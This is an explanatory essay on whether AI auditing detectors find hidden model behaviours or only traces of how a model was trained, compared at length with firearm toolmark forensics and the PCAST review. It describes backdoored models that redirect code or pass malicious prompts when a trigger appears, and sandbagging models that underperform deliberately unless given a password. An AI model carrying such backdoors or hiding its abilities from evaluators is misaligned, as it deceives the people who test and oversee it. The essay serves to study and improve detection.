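# Whether AI auditing classifiers detect what a model learned or how it was made

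## What does an auditing classifier read, and what could it be reading instead?

An auditing classifier, or detector, takes a trained AI model, or a sample of its outputs, and returns a verdict or score on whether the model has a specified unwanted behaviour, such as a hidden response to a secret phrase or deliberate underperformance on a safety test. Researchers mostly develop these detectors on two collections of models, one with the behaviour and one without, and report how well the scores separate the two. But the collections tend to differ in other ways too. Training a model to have the behaviour leaves traces of its own, which a classifier can pick up just as easily as the behaviour itself. Forensic scientists have long faced a similar problem with toolmarks, the scratches that a tool leaves on whatever it cuts. A match between two marks may point to one particular tool, or only to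 the way a factory made a whole batch of tools.

### Fine-tuning and the behaviours it can hide

A neural network's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large language model has billions of them. Training from scratch is expensive, so most developers start with a *base model* that someone else has trained and *fine-tune* it, which means they continue the training on a smaller set of their own examples. A full fine-tune changes most or all of the weights. A *LoRA adapter* (short for low-rank adaptation) leaves the weights unchanged and adds a correction to them. If W is one of the base model's weight matrices, the adapted model uses W + ΔW, where ΔW is the product of a tall thin matrix and a short wide one. The adapter's *rank* is the width of the thin matrix. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 and a rank of 16, the adapter stores 128,000 numbers instead of 16 million, and people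 share adapters as small separate files. A model's *training provenance* is how it was made, including its base model, data sources, training method and settings. Its *learned behaviour* is what it does or tends to do as a result.

A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular *trigger* is in the input. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, planted one in a small code-writing model. When asked for code that contacts a certain web address, the model normally complies, but if the request also mentions a project code name such as "the Beech trial", the code contacts a different address. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, planted a backdoor in an adapter for detecting malicious prompts with only 25 poisoned examples, about 4% of the training set. The adapter passed every malicious prompt as harmless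 when the trigger was present, while its accuracy on the ordinary test, without the trigger, stayed around 95%.

*Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance on a test of ability. Developers and governments use such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs, so a model that hides a dangerous skill could be released with too few.

Researchers can grade a detector only on models whose true condition they know, so they build *model organisms*, which are models deliberately trained to have a known unwanted behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 of them covering 14 behaviours, including sycophancy and secret geopolitical loyalties, all trained not to confess when asked. A *matched control* is a model made in the same way as an organism but without the behaviour. Test results depend heavily on how closely the controls match, and on the organism itself. *How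 to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) points out that an organism whose training left an obvious signature will make some detection methods look better than they are, since they can find the signature without being good at finding the behaviour in a realistic model.

### Why auditors want detectors at all

Running a model and looking at what it does reveals a backdoor only if a test input happens to contain the trigger, which the tester doesn't know. Inputs that resemble the trigger may not activate the backdoor either. Lelle's model, trained on one citation of an internet standard (an "RFC" number), reacted to citations of other RFCs 96% of the time on average, but to similar-looking citations of other bodies' standards only 17% of the time.

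Outputs can also mislead an auditor who has plenty of them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models, including two sandbaggers that did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A blue team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers using transcripts, prompting and some measurements of the models' internals. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and accused all three benign models, which the red team had given odd habits, such as heavy use of double negatives, to cause false alarms. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the blue team classified two correctly. Five models and one blue team are too few to estimate an error rate, and the red team was trying to win, but the blue team made a serious effort and still couldn't reliably tell the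 sandbaggers from the benign models.

Hugging Face (2026), the largest public hub, counted more than two million public models in its spring review, including over 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen family. Fortune (2026) reported that by August Alibaba was claiming more than 300,000, though probably on a looser definition of a derivative. Companies deploy many models that a contractor or a stranger has fine-tuned. A hub that wanted to vet every upload would need a test that takes little compute and doesn't require its users to know what to look for.

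Running a model can still reveal more than inspecting its internals. On the same 47 backdoored models, Bulut's language-model reviewer caught 40 from a summary of the weights and 46 from a summary of how the outputs had shifted on six ordinary tasks.

### Weights, activations and outputs

A detector that works from *weights* examines the model's parameters without running it. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) take the changes that an adapter makes to four matrices in one layer of the network and compute five statistics for each, including the overall size of the change and how far a single direction dominates it. A logistic regression then classifies the adapter by converting a weighted sum of these twenty numbers into a score between 0 and 1. In each of three model families, it correctly classified all 100 adapters in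 a test set of 50 backdoored and 50 benign adapters that had not been used to train it.

*Activations* are the intermediate numbers the network computes while processing an input. The usual detector for activations is a linear probe, a weighted sum that researchers fit to be high when, for example, the model is being deceptive. *Outputs* are the text or images the model produces, and methods that use only outputs are called black-box.

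How a model was made leaves traces in its text as well as its weights. Wang and colleagues, for example, measure how well a judge can tell a model organism's written reasoning on school maths problems from the base model's. The problems are unrelated to the planted behaviour, so any difference the judge detects is a by-product of the organism's training.

### Scores and error rates

Suppose a detector scores nine models. Four have a backdoor and get 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. Five are clean and get 0.7, 0.4, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.1. If the auditor flags everything above 0.5, the detector catches three of the four backdoored models, a *true positive rate* of 75%, and wrongly flags one of the five clean ones, a *false positive rate* of 20%. Lowering the threshold to catch more backdoored models can also flag more clean ones. *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability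 that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. Here there are 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the backdoored model scores higher in 5 + 5 + 4 + 3 = 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.0.

Bulut reports that a reviewer working from weights flagged 40 of 47 positive models, a true positive rate of 85%, and 7 of 320 clean models, a false positive rate of 2.2%. Its AUROC was 0.968.

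All of these quantities are computed from the scores and the labels. The reason that the scores differ doesn't enter into them anywhere.

### Three signals that can separate the same models

*Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) addresses how to screen image-model adapters for specialisation in child sexual abuse material. Adapters can't be tested by their output, because producing this material is a crime. In setting out what a good screening method should respond to, the paper distinguishes three kinds of signal that could each predict the right label.

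A classifier may read the content itself, meaning whatever persists across datasets, training runs and implementation choices because it belongs to the harmful category. For a backdoor or for sandbagging, the equivalent is the learned behaviour. The classifier may instead read *dataset identity*, the peculiarities of one training set. If every backdoored model in a study learned from the same poisoned file, a classifier can succeed by recognising that file's phrasing and formatting, and it will then fail on the next attacker's file. The third possibility is *training artefacts* (the paper calls them development artifacts), which are measurable traces of provenance that the behaviour does not require, such as the rank of an adapter or the size of the weight change.

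Suriyakumar and colleagues define a harmful adapter as one fine-tuned directly on harmful data, so their label describes how the adapter was made. Training on such data usually produces the corresponding behaviour, but not always. Bulut trained 64 models on hidden rules proposed by another language model, and only 29 passed a check that they had learned the rule and otherwise behaved normally. A detector that flagged the other 35 would be right about their training data but might well be wrong about their behaviour.

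In *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) trained 16,000 small image-recognition networks with randomly chosen settings, then trained further classifiers to guess those settings from the networks' weights. The classifiers could tell which dataset a network had learned from, but they were generally better at identifying the optimiser (the rule for updating weights) and the method for drawing the starting weights. The networks were tiny by current standards, and this difference may not hold for language models.

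Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) provide evidence closer to today's adapters in *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*. They fine-tuned an image generator on sets of one to six pictures and kept every other setting fixed. Smaller sets produced larger weight changes, probably because the model overfits a tiny set faster. A classifier given only the size of the change in each layer identified the exact number of pictures 65% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing.

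### A perfect score from the learning rate

In a hypothetical example, a researcher trains a hundred adapters with a backdoor and a hundred without. The backdoored ones get a high *learning rate*, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights, and the clean ones get a low rate, perhaps only because two colleagues split the work. Other things being equal, a higher learning rate gives a larger total change. *The Primacy of Magnitude in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2025) lists it, on theoretical grounds, among the factors that set the size of an adapter's update. In this example, the backdoored adapters have sizes between 8 and 12 on some scale, and the clean ones between 2 and 4.

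The rule "flag anything above 6" now classifies all two hundred correctly, with an AUROC of 1.0. Holding back some of the adapters for testing, the standard precaution in machine learning, does not expose the problem, because the held-back adapters have the same link between backdoor and learning rate as the rest. A more sophisticated classifier would be no safer. If it receives the raw weights, it can compute their size, and training would favor doing so because no other feature could do better on these data.

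Then the colleagues swap learning rates and train two hundred more adapters. The backdoored adapters now have sizes between 2 and 4, and all of them pass. The clean ones have sizes between 8 and 12, and the rule flags all of them. Accuracy and AUROC are both 0%, while random guessing would score about 50%. The rule was detecting learning rate through its effect on adapter size, rather than detecting backdoors. Learning rate was a *confound*, a difference between the groups that could explain the result in place of the property under study.

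Real studies are rarely this crude, but training settings can differ with content outside the laboratory too. Among adapters that Suriyakumar and colleagues collected from a public site, the sexually explicit ones had a median learning rate twice that of the rest.

### The question in two parts

What one would like to know about a detector can be put as a pair of hypothetical changes to a model that it has correctly flagged:

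- If the behaviour were kept and the making changed, would the verdict stay the same?
- If the making were kept and the behaviour removed, would the verdict change?

A classifier that detects the behaviour itself must meet two conditions. Let D(b, m) be its verdict on a model with behaviour b, present or absent, made by recipe m. First, models with the behaviour must get the same verdict whatever the recipe, so D(present, m) = D(present, m′) for any two recipes. Second, models with and without the behaviour must get different verdicts when made by the same recipe, so D(present, m) ≠ D(absent, m) for each recipe. If the only verdicts are flag and pass, these conditions also guarantee that clean models pass however they were made.

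Neither part is enough alone. A detector that flags everything passes the first part, because changing the recipe never changes its verdict. A detector that recognises a backdoor only in rank-16 adapters can pass the second if the test uses only rank-16 adapters. The size rule from the invented example fails both parts.

In practice, "the verdict" has to mean error rates over many models, and "any recipe" has to mean any that an auditor could plausibly encounter. The idea of holding something fixed also raises two difficulties.

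Changing how a model is trained can weaken the behaviour it learns. When Lelle cut the adapter rank from 16 to 8 and kept the same 25 poisoned examples, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to about 53%. If a detector stops flagging the model after such a change, it may be correctly tracking the weaker behaviour. Anyone who changes the training therefore has to measure the behaviour again before interpreting the detector's verdict.

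Removing the behaviour always changes how the model was made a little, because the behaviour came from the training data. The best anyone can do is change as little else as possible. In his matched pairs, Bulut gave the backdoored and clean models the same training tasks and settings, and changed only the answers to tasks that contained the trigger phrase. The two colleagues with different learning rates had no such pairs. Their first two hundred adapters covered only two of the four combinations of behaviour and learning rate, and answering either part of the question requires a crossed design with all four.

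## Do toolmarks identify one tool or the way a batch of tools was made?

Tools mark what they touch because hard metal leaves its surface pattern on softer material. A gun barrel has spiral grooves, called *rifling*, that spin the bullet so it flies straight. As the bullet squeezes through, tiny irregularities in the barrel scratch fine parallel lines, called *striae*, along its sides. The firing pin dents the base of the cartridge case, and the pressure of the shot drives the base against the *breech face*, the metal surface behind it. Hand tools leave the same two kinds of mark. A screwdriver dragged across a lock plate leaves striae, and a chisel pressed into soft metal leaves an impression.

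To find out whether a suspect's gun fired a bullet from a crime scene, an examiner fires the gun into a tank of water, recovers the undamaged bullet and puts both bullets under a *comparison microscope*. This is a pair of microscopes joined by an optical bridge, which shows the bullets side by side. The examiner first checks large features such as the number of grooves, and eliminates the gun if these differ. If they agree, the examiner turns the bullets to see whether the striae line up. *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study* (Dorfman and Valliant, 2022) reproduces the profession's scale of verdicts: identification, elimination, three grades of inconclusive, and unsuitable for examination.

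### Class, subclass and individual characteristics

Examiners sort marks by how many tools could have made them. Cuellar (2025) defines three kinds in *The Neglected Error*. *Class characteristics* are design features fixed before manufacture, such as calibre or the direction the rifling twists. *Individual characteristics* are random imperfections from manufacture, use or damage that distinguish one tool from all others. *Subclass characteristics* are features that tools from the same manufacturing process share but other tools of the same design do not.

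Nichols (2018), a firearms examiner, illustrates the difference with six hypothetical tool tips, a bit like screwdriver tips, that a factory finishes one after another with the same cutter. (Factories don't usually make screwdrivers this way.) The cutter's edge has microscopic nicks, so it leaves the same pattern of ridges on all six tips. To find out which of the factory's cutters finished a tip, someone could compare the tip's ridges with a test cut, and the ridges would be individual characteristics for that purpose.

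If a burglar presses one of the tips into a metal window frame, the mark shows the ridges, but any of the other five tips would have left the same ones. The ridges are only subclass characteristics when the police want to know which tip the burglar used. A chip that one tip had picked up in use would be an individual characteristic. So the same ridges can be individual or subclass characteristics, depending on what the examiner is trying to identify.

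Subclass marks can be mistaken for individual ones because both are fine, irregular ridges, and a ridge's appearance doesn't show how many other tools have it. Even an undamaged cutter can produce subclass marks. According to Nichols, the risk depends largely on how the waste metal comes away. When a sharp edge cuts ductile metal, the waste tends to peel off in one continuous chip, leaving a surface that is mostly a copy of the edge. Brittle metal breaks off in small chips, which roughen the surface differently each time. Manufacturers like smooth finishes and long-lasting cutters, which also tend to make successive parts more alike.

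Whether toolmarks identify one tool or a batch depends mostly on the last step in the tool's manufacture. Forging can leave shared marks on a batch of chisels, but grinding the tips afterwards replaces those marks with individual ones. One surface can carry both kinds. Nichols cites a study of three firing pins turned consecutively on a lathe, which shared subclass marks but also had finer marks that differed between pins.

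Examiners have known about the problem since at least the 1930s, when one textbook called it "family likeness", and it still turns up in real cases. *The Potential for and Persistence of Subclass Characteristics on the Breech Faces* (Lightstone, 2010) followed up a report of two Smith & Wesson pistols, found during routine casework, that shared extensive subclass marks. *Subclass Carryover in Smith & Wesson M&P 15-22 Rifle Firing Pins* (Lee et al., 2016) describes a rifle in a Michigan police laboratory whose firing pin seemed to have such marks. Tests on more rifles of that model confirmed it, and the cause appeared to be the firing-pin supplier's manufacturing process.

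An examiner who has the gun can inspect the surface that made the mark. If police recovered only bullets or cartridge cases, the examiner may be unable to rule out subclass influence, according to the Global Forensic and Justice Center's *Firearm Examiner Training*. The course advises examiners who suspect it to research how that make and model was made, read the literature and ask colleagues. Interpreting a toolmark correctly can therefore require information about manufacturing that isn't in the mark.

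The boundaries between the categories of characteristics are less clear in practice than in theory. Cuellar describes a proficiency test in which 80 examiners justified an elimination by citing different class characteristics, while 56 reported that the class characteristics were the same and only the individual ones differed.

### "Sufficient agreement" and the charge of circularity

Having dealt with shared marks, the examiner still has to decide how much resemblance is enough. The standard answer comes from the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners (AFTE), the profession's main body, which formalised its theory of identification in 1985. The National Institute of Justice's *AFTE Theory of Identification*, part of a US government training course, gives the text, which has three principles:

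- An examiner may give an opinion of common origin when the unique surface contours of two toolmarks are in "sufficient agreement".
- Agreement is significant when it exceeds the best agreement known between marks from different tools and is consistent with the agreement found between marks from the same tool. To call it sufficient means that the chance of another tool having made the mark is "so remote as to be considered a practical impossibility".
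- The interpretation is subjective, though founded on scientific principles and on the examiner's training and experience.

PCAST, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, called this circular in its 2016 review of forensic methods. On PCAST's reading, examiners may conclude that two marks have a common origin if the marks sufficiently agree, and marks sufficiently agree if the examiner is convinced that a different origin is extremely unlikely. The examiner's conclusion is therefore part of the definition of sufficient agreement, so someone who doubts the conclusion has no independent standard to check it against.

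The charge of circularity is fair for part of the theory, but it leaves out the comparison with marks from different tools. If the best agreement between known non-matches were a measured quantity, the standard would be an ordinary threshold and not circular. But each examiner uses their own benchmark, which the National Institute of Justice's course describes as the best non-match in the examiner's own experience, ideally acquired during initial training. Two examiners who trained on different collections can therefore have different thresholds. An examiner who has never seen two tools with strong subclass marks in common will have set the threshold too low for tools that share such marks.

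The examiners reply partly by appealing to training. In its *Response to seven questions related to forensic science* (2015), sent to PCAST during its review, AFTE argues that possible exceptions should be researched and published, while a large body of confirming evidence from training programmes and experiments "will forever remain unpublished". This argument is weak as it stands, because outsiders can't count the errors in unpublished exercises. PCAST (2017) replied in an addendum that experience and training help examiners apply a valid method properly but can't establish that the method is valid.

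AFTE's better argument comes from studies of consecutively manufactured tools. A cutter changes slightly with every part it makes, so parts cut one after another should be the most alike. If examiners can tell even these apart, they should have less trouble with two guns picked at random.

### Ten barrels in a row

The largest of these studies, reported in *An Update on a World Wide Study of Bullets* (Hamby, Warren and colleagues, 2024), has been running for more than twenty years. The researchers fired 1,680 cartridges through each of ten consecutively rifled barrels, swapping the barrels in a single Ruger 9mm pistol. From these bullets they made 240 test sets, each with two labelled bullets from every barrel and 15 unlabelled ones. The unlabelled bullets included one to three from each barrel, and participants had to say which barrel had fired each one.

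By 2024, 792 people in 36 countries had taken the test, including 67 who took an earlier version. Each person examined 15 bullets, for a total of about 11,900 answers. Five participants gave a total of eight inconclusive answers, and nobody assigned a bullet to the wrong barrel. The true error rate could still be above zero, so Hamby and colleagues estimated it with a Bayesian model. Their most conservative estimate was 0.03%, with a 95% probability interval extending to 0.1%.

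If the barrels had left only subclass marks, common to all ten, participants would have been guessing and would have got about one bullet in ten right. Evidently each barrel also left its own marks, and examiners could read them.

But the test was a *closed set*, meaning the right barrel was always among the ten. PCAST points out that a participant can get a perfect score on such a test by matching each bullet to whichever labelled sample looks closest. In casework, the gun that fired the bullet may not be among those examined. The examiner then has to recognize that the closest match isn't close enough. "Sufficient agreement" is supposed to govern that judgment, but the ten-barrel test never requires examiners to make it. PCAST found much higher rates of error and of inconclusive answers in studies where the right gun could be missing.

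The test was also easier than much casework in smaller ways. Hamby and colleagues grouped the bullets by firing order so that the labelled and unlabelled bullets in a set came from barrels in a similar state of wear. They also checked whether the bullets in a random tenth of the sets had enough surface detail to be matched.

Some of AFTE's other evidence avoids the closed-set problem because nobody has to choose an answer. In one study on its list, researchers scanned 90 cartridge cases fired with ten consecutively made pistol slides (the slide is the moving upper part of the pistol, and its breech face marks the case). A computer then compared the cases in 8,010 pairings. Similarity scores averaged 0.82 for cases from the same slide and 0.20 for cases from different slides, with no overlap between the two groups. This gap provides the measured threshold that the AFTE theory lacks, but it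 comes from ten slides made by one process. A cutoff that works for them could be too low for slides that a different process had made more alike.

Consecutively made tools are a hard test only if the manufacturing process passes marks from one to the next. AFTE cites a study of ten Hi-Point pistols with sanded breech faces. The sanding left individual marks and no subclass influence, so telling those pistols apart is weak evidence that examiners can distinguish guns that share subclass marks. AFTE also cites a more relevant study, in which the cartridge cases had substantial subclass marks and examiners made no false identifications. But that study also used a closed set, with only three guns.

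A better study would keep the consecutively rifled barrels but sometimes leave out the one that fired the test bullet. The Houston Forensic Science Center has since designed such a study, according to the Forensic Technology Center of Excellence. It uses ten consecutively rifled barrels, three others and four different open-set test kits.

AFTE has moved away from the idea that every tool's marks are provably unique. In a response to a Maryland court case, it called uniqueness "an impossible thing to prove". PCAST had already argued that toolmark evidence can be useful without uniqueness, provided that tests have shown how often examiners are right.

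### Bullet lead: good chemistry, wrong conclusion

Examiners can't use a comparison microscope to match a bullet to a gun if police have no gun or the bullet is too mangled to show striae. From the 1960s, investigators could use *comparative bullet-lead analysis* instead. The FBI took three samples from each bullet, heated them in a plasma, and used the light their atoms emitted to measure the concentrations of seven elements: arsenic, antimony, tin, copper, bismuth, silver and cadmium. If a crime-scene bullet matched one from the suspect's home on all seven, an FBI expert would typically testify that they probably came from the same "source".

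In 2002 the FBI asked the National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academies, to review the method. *Forensic Analysis* (2004), the council's report, found that the instrument was the best available and that the seven elements were well chosen. It was more critical of the statistics. The FBI's written procedure, known as chaining, compared bullets in sequence and could group bullets A and C because each resembled B, even if A and C differed. By then the FBI seemed to have switched to comparing bullets directly, for which it claimed a false match rate of 1 in 2,500. The council recommended better tests and tighter quality control.

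Those problems were fixable. The larger problem was that a match could at best show that two bullets came from the same uniform volume of lead. Most bullet lead in the United States comes from recycled car batteries, which smelters melt down and cast into blocks for ammunition makers, and the committee found that a uniform volume could be anything from a 70-pound billet to a 200,000-pound melt. A common .22 bullet weighs 40 grains, or 1/175 of a pound, so the billet would make about 12,000 matching bullets and the melt 35 million. Manufacturers produced some nine billion bullets each year.

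Jurors wanted to know whether the bullet came from the defendant's ammunition, but chemical analysis couldn't establish this, however precise it was. Different volumes of lead sometimes matched by coincidence. Factories also mixed bullets from different melts, and the FBI's own research had found up to 14 distinct compositions in a single box, so two bullets from the same box might not match. No one had data on where each batch was sold. If a small town had received one large shipment, half its households might own matching bullets.

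The National Research Council accepted testimony that a match makes it more likely that two bullets came from the same volume of lead. But it found no support for linking a bullet to a particular box of ammunition, and it warned experts not to state a probability that the bullet came from the defendant.

The FBI stopped the tests after the report and made the decision permanent in September 2005. According to FBI (2007), the main reason was that neither scientists nor manufacturers could definitively evaluate the significance of a match. The FBI's laboratory had performed the analysis in about 2,500 cases since the early 1980s, and prosecutors had introduced the results at trial in fewer than a fifth. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Criminal Convictions in Question After FBI Bullet Evidence Discredited* summarises an investigation by the *Washington Post* and *60 Minutes*, which found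 at least 250 such cases. Courts had already reversed some of the convictions, and defendants were challenging others, more than a dozen in all.

The claimed false match rate of 1 in 2,500 concerned whether two pieces of lead had the same composition. It didn't measure how many other people owned bullets of that composition. An auditing classifier's test score can be limited in the same way. If a detector is picking up a learning rate rather than a backdoor, the strength of a positive result as evidence of a backdoor depends on how many harmless adapters people train at the same rate. A test on one laboratory's models can't measure that.

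### From tools to models

The three kinds of characteristic have rough counterparts in AI:

| Characteristic | In a firearm | In a model |
|---|---|---|
| Class | Design features, such as calibre and number of grooves | The base model, with its architecture and original weights |
| Subclass | Marks from a cutter that finished several guns in a row | Traces of a training run, such as the data file, learning rate or adapter rank |
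| Individual | Marks from one gun's own imperfections | The learned behaviour |

Both fields make mistakes in the case shown in the middle row. Adapters from a single experiment are like the six tips from one cutter, and a training artefact in their weights may look just like a trace of the backdoor. Testing on held-back adapters from the same experiment can't distinguish the two, because those adapters can carry the same artefact.

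Consecutively made barrels also have a counterpart in AI auditing, the matched control. The barrels share nearly everything about their manufacture, so an examiner who can tell them apart must be using something other than what they share. Likewise, a detector that can tell model organisms from their matched controls must be using something other than what the two have in common.

Toolmark examiners and model auditors have different goals, though. An examiner needs to identify which gun fired a bullet, even among guns of the same model that do the same thing, so a signature found in only one gun is ideal evidence. Auditors want to detect a behaviour whatever its source. They can use a signature found in only one training run to catch further copies from that run, but for nothing else.

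A learned behaviour resembles an individual mark only in that it is what the investigator is looking for. It spreads more like calibre, which any number of factories can produce independently. Unlike calibre, though, a hidden behaviour isn't easy to measure.

In another study that AFTE cites, researchers fired 20,000 bullets through one machine-gun barrel and could still identify the barrel from every bullet they collected, although some of the marks had changed. The study tested whether identification survives changes in the condition of a single source. Because of the inversion, an auditor has to test whether a detector still recognises the same behaviour when it comes from different sources.

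## What did the official reviews say would count as proof?

Between 2008 and 2016, three panels of scientists reviewed the evidence for firearms examination. They asked how anyone could know how often examiners match bullets to guns correctly, though none claimed that examiners can't do it. The last panel set conditions for measuring that accuracy, and these would suit almost any detector.

### The reviews of 2008 and 2009

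The first panel considered a proposal from some US lawmakers for a national database with images of the marks from every new gun, which police could search using a cartridge case from a crime scene. Its report, the National Research Council's *Ballistic Imaging* (2008), advised against the database, partly because a search among so many similar guns would return too many near matches.

The database would have relied on two assumptions that examiners also make: that different guns leave different marks (uniqueness), and that one gun keeps leaving the same marks (reproducibility). The committee found that nobody had fully demonstrated either assumption. It called for general research on both and warned examiners not to imply "a firm statistical basis when none has been demonstrated". But it didn't judge firearms identification as a whole, which was outside its assignment.

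In its reply, AFTE (2008) disputed three of the committee's conclusions, including those about the two assumptions and the need for more research. It referred readers to earlier papers in which examiners had defended the field's foundations.

A second committee reviewed the forensic sciences generally, on instructions from Congress. Its 2009 report, the National Academies' *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, concluded that only nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to consistently link evidence to a specific person or source. The committee accepted that a toolmark's class characteristics narrow down the possible tools and that individual marks might sometimes suggest a single one. But researchers knew too little about how much tools vary to specify how many points of similarity a given level of confidence requires.

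The National Academies committee pointed out that a method too weak for court may still supply leads. It also said that bite-mark comparison might reliably exclude a suspect even if it can't identify one.

AFTE was more conciliatory this time. *The Response of the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners* (2009) counted six of the thirteen recommendations as relevant to AFTE's members and reported that the profession already met some of their requirements. Several of the six concerned good practice, such as accreditation, quality control and a code of ethics, all of which a laboratory can do well on without knowing how often its examiners are wrong.

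### Foundational validity and validity as applied

In 2015 President Obama asked PCAST what else forensic science needed. PCAST answered in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), which covers only feature-comparison methods. In these methods, someone compares patterns in two samples to judge whether they have the same source. PCAST divided the validity of such a method into two parts.

*Foundational validity* is a property of the method in general. It requires empirical studies that show the method is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, and that measure the degree of each. A method is repeatable if the same examiner gives the same answer when shown the same samples again, and reproducible if different examiners agree. It is accurate if examiners get the right answer, both when the samples come from the same source and when they come from different sources.

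Repeatability and reproducibility don't guarantee accuracy. In the learning-rate example, the size rule was perfectly repeatable and reproducible, but it was wrong about every adapter after the swap.

*Validity as applied* concerns a particular case. The examiner must be able to use the method, which PCAST wanted proficiency tests to establish, and must have used it properly. The examiner must also report the error rates from the studies, claim no more than the studies support, and show that the studies' samples were relevant to the case. For example, an error rate measured on well-preserved bullets may be a poor guide to a crushed one.

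PCAST matched the two parts to the wording of Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which governs expert testimony in US federal courts. The rule requires that the principles and methods be reliable and that the expert apply them reliably to the facts.

### Why experience wasn't enough

Examiners seldom learn the right answers from casework. An examiner can compare bullets for thirty years without learning which identifications were wrong, because in most cases nobody knows for certain which gun fired the bullet. Examiners had long defended their field by pointing to their experience and their agreement with one another, but without that feedback, neither is much evidence that their identifications are correct.

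PCAST's review of microscopic hair comparison describes errors that decades of use by FBI examiners hadn't revealed. In 2002, FBI researchers retested hairs from past cases with mitochondrial DNA. In 9 of the 80 cases where examiners had been unable to distinguish two hairs (about one in nine), the DNA showed that the hairs came from different people.

Nor, in PCAST's view, could certification, accreditation or written protocols show that a method works.

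### What PCAST required of a study

PCAST distinguished objective methods, whose steps are defined well enough to need little human judgement, from subjective ones. Firearms examination is subjective, because the decisive steps happen in the examiner's head. The way to test it is therefore a *black-box study*, in which researchers give examiners samples of known origin and record only their answers. PCAST set these conditions for a study, or a body of studies, to establish validity:

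- It has many examiners and many samples, and the samples represent those the method will meet in use.
- Neither the examiners nor the people they deal with know the right answers.
- The researchers fix the design and the analysis in advance.
- People with no stake in the outcome run or oversee it.
- Other scientists can get the data and check the results.
- More than one group has done such a study, with similar results.

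Someone testing an auditing classifier could adopt the whole list, since none of it is specific to guns. The requirement for representative samples would be the hardest to meet. A study could satisfy every other condition and still produce a meaningless error rate if all its backdoored adapters were trained with a high learning rate. Repeating the study wouldn't help if the second research team trained its adapters the same way.

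### The verdicts on DNA, fingerprints and firearms

PCAST accepted DNA analysis for samples from one person and for simple mixtures, such as a victim and one attacker. Complex mixtures were harder to interpret, and PCAST rejected an older method, the combined probability of inclusion, because it left too much to the analyst's judgement. Newer software, known as probabilistic genotyping, calculates how well different combinations of contributors would explain the data. PCAST accepted it only for the kinds of mixtures on which researchers had adequately tested it, which at the time meant mixtures of three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least a fifth of the DNA.

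Fingerprint comparison also passed, based on two black-box studies. But PCAST thought its false positive rate was probably higher than jurors would expect. The rate could be as high as 1 in 306 according to one study, and 1 in 18 according to the other.

PCAST found that firearms examination fell short because only one study had an appropriate design. That study put the false positive rate at about 1 in 66, and possibly as high as 1 in 46. PCAST left admissibility to the courts, but said that examiners who testified should report these figures.

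### Were the criteria too narrow?

The replies to PCAST came quickly. The FBI accused it of making up its own criteria and ignoring numerous published studies that seemed to meet them. Attorney General Loretta Lynch announced that the Justice Department would not adopt PCAST's recommendations on admissibility. AFTE objected that PCAST had set aside decades of validation research. Much of that research consisted of set-based tests, like the one with ten consecutively rifled barrels.

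In January 2021 the Justice Department published a longer critique. It was unsigned, as Carter (2021) notes in *DOJ’s Forensic Science Guidance is Putting the Innocent At-Risk*. Albright (2021), in *The US Department of Justice stumbles on visual perception*, summarizes its three objections: PCAST wrongly treated forensic comparison as a kind of measurement, set inflexible criteria for validity, and relied too heavily on black-box studies for error rates.

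There is a good case for the second objection. Scientists usually consider what a study's flaws could have caused and combine it with studies that have different flaws, rather than discard it for missing one condition on a list. Epidemiologists, for example, established without a randomised trial that smoking causes lung cancer. The ten-barrel test was too easy in one respect but unusually hard in another, and ignoring it altogether wastes information. PCAST's threshold also looks somewhat arbitrary, since fingerprint analysis passed with two suitable studies and firearms analysis failed with one.

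The Department also argued that no single error rate applies to every laboratory, examiner and case. This is true, and PCAST partly concedes it by insisting on relevant samples. But the argument doesn't help an examiner who wants to testify to a near-certain match. If a study's average error rate can't be applied to the case, the examiner has even less evidence for that testimony.

The Department argued that examiners compare patterns without measuring them, so the standards of measurement science don't apply. Albright, a neuroscientist, replied that an examiner's brain, like a laboratory instrument, measures how similar two patterns are and checks the result against a threshold. But nobody can see the brain's measurement or its threshold, so a verdict of "identification" doesn't show how strong the evidence was. Albright's account of the psychology is persuasive, but PCAST's demand for error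 rates doesn't depend on it, because researchers can count examiners' wrong answers whether or not the process is called measurement. The strength of an auditing classifier's evidence is easier to assess than an examiner's because its developers can publish both its scores and its threshold.

### The 2017 addendum

After the FBI complained about missing studies, PCAST invited the Justice Department and others to name them. The Department eventually answered that it had none to add, according to PCAST's addendum of January 2017. Other respondents suggested papers, but PCAST kept its conclusion about firearms.

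Firearms specialists within the federal body that develops forensic standards made the best defence of set-based tests. They argued that these tests resemble real work, since examiners often begin by sorting the ammunition from a crime scene. PCAST disagreed, partly because closed sets had produced such different error rates, and partly because examiners testify that a specific gun fired a specific bullet, not about how they sorted the ammunition.

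That addresses the claim that a closed set can stand in for a black-box study, but not the broader complaint that PCAST turned a question of degree into a pass or a fail. *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* (2025) instead treats validity as a continuum, with fingerprints as its main example. Several forensic disciplines now have much more good research than they did in 2009, and laboratories and lawyers have started to ask how much is enough. A continuum describes the evidence better, though a judge still has to decide whether to allow the testimony.

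### Four guidelines, and the step to a single case

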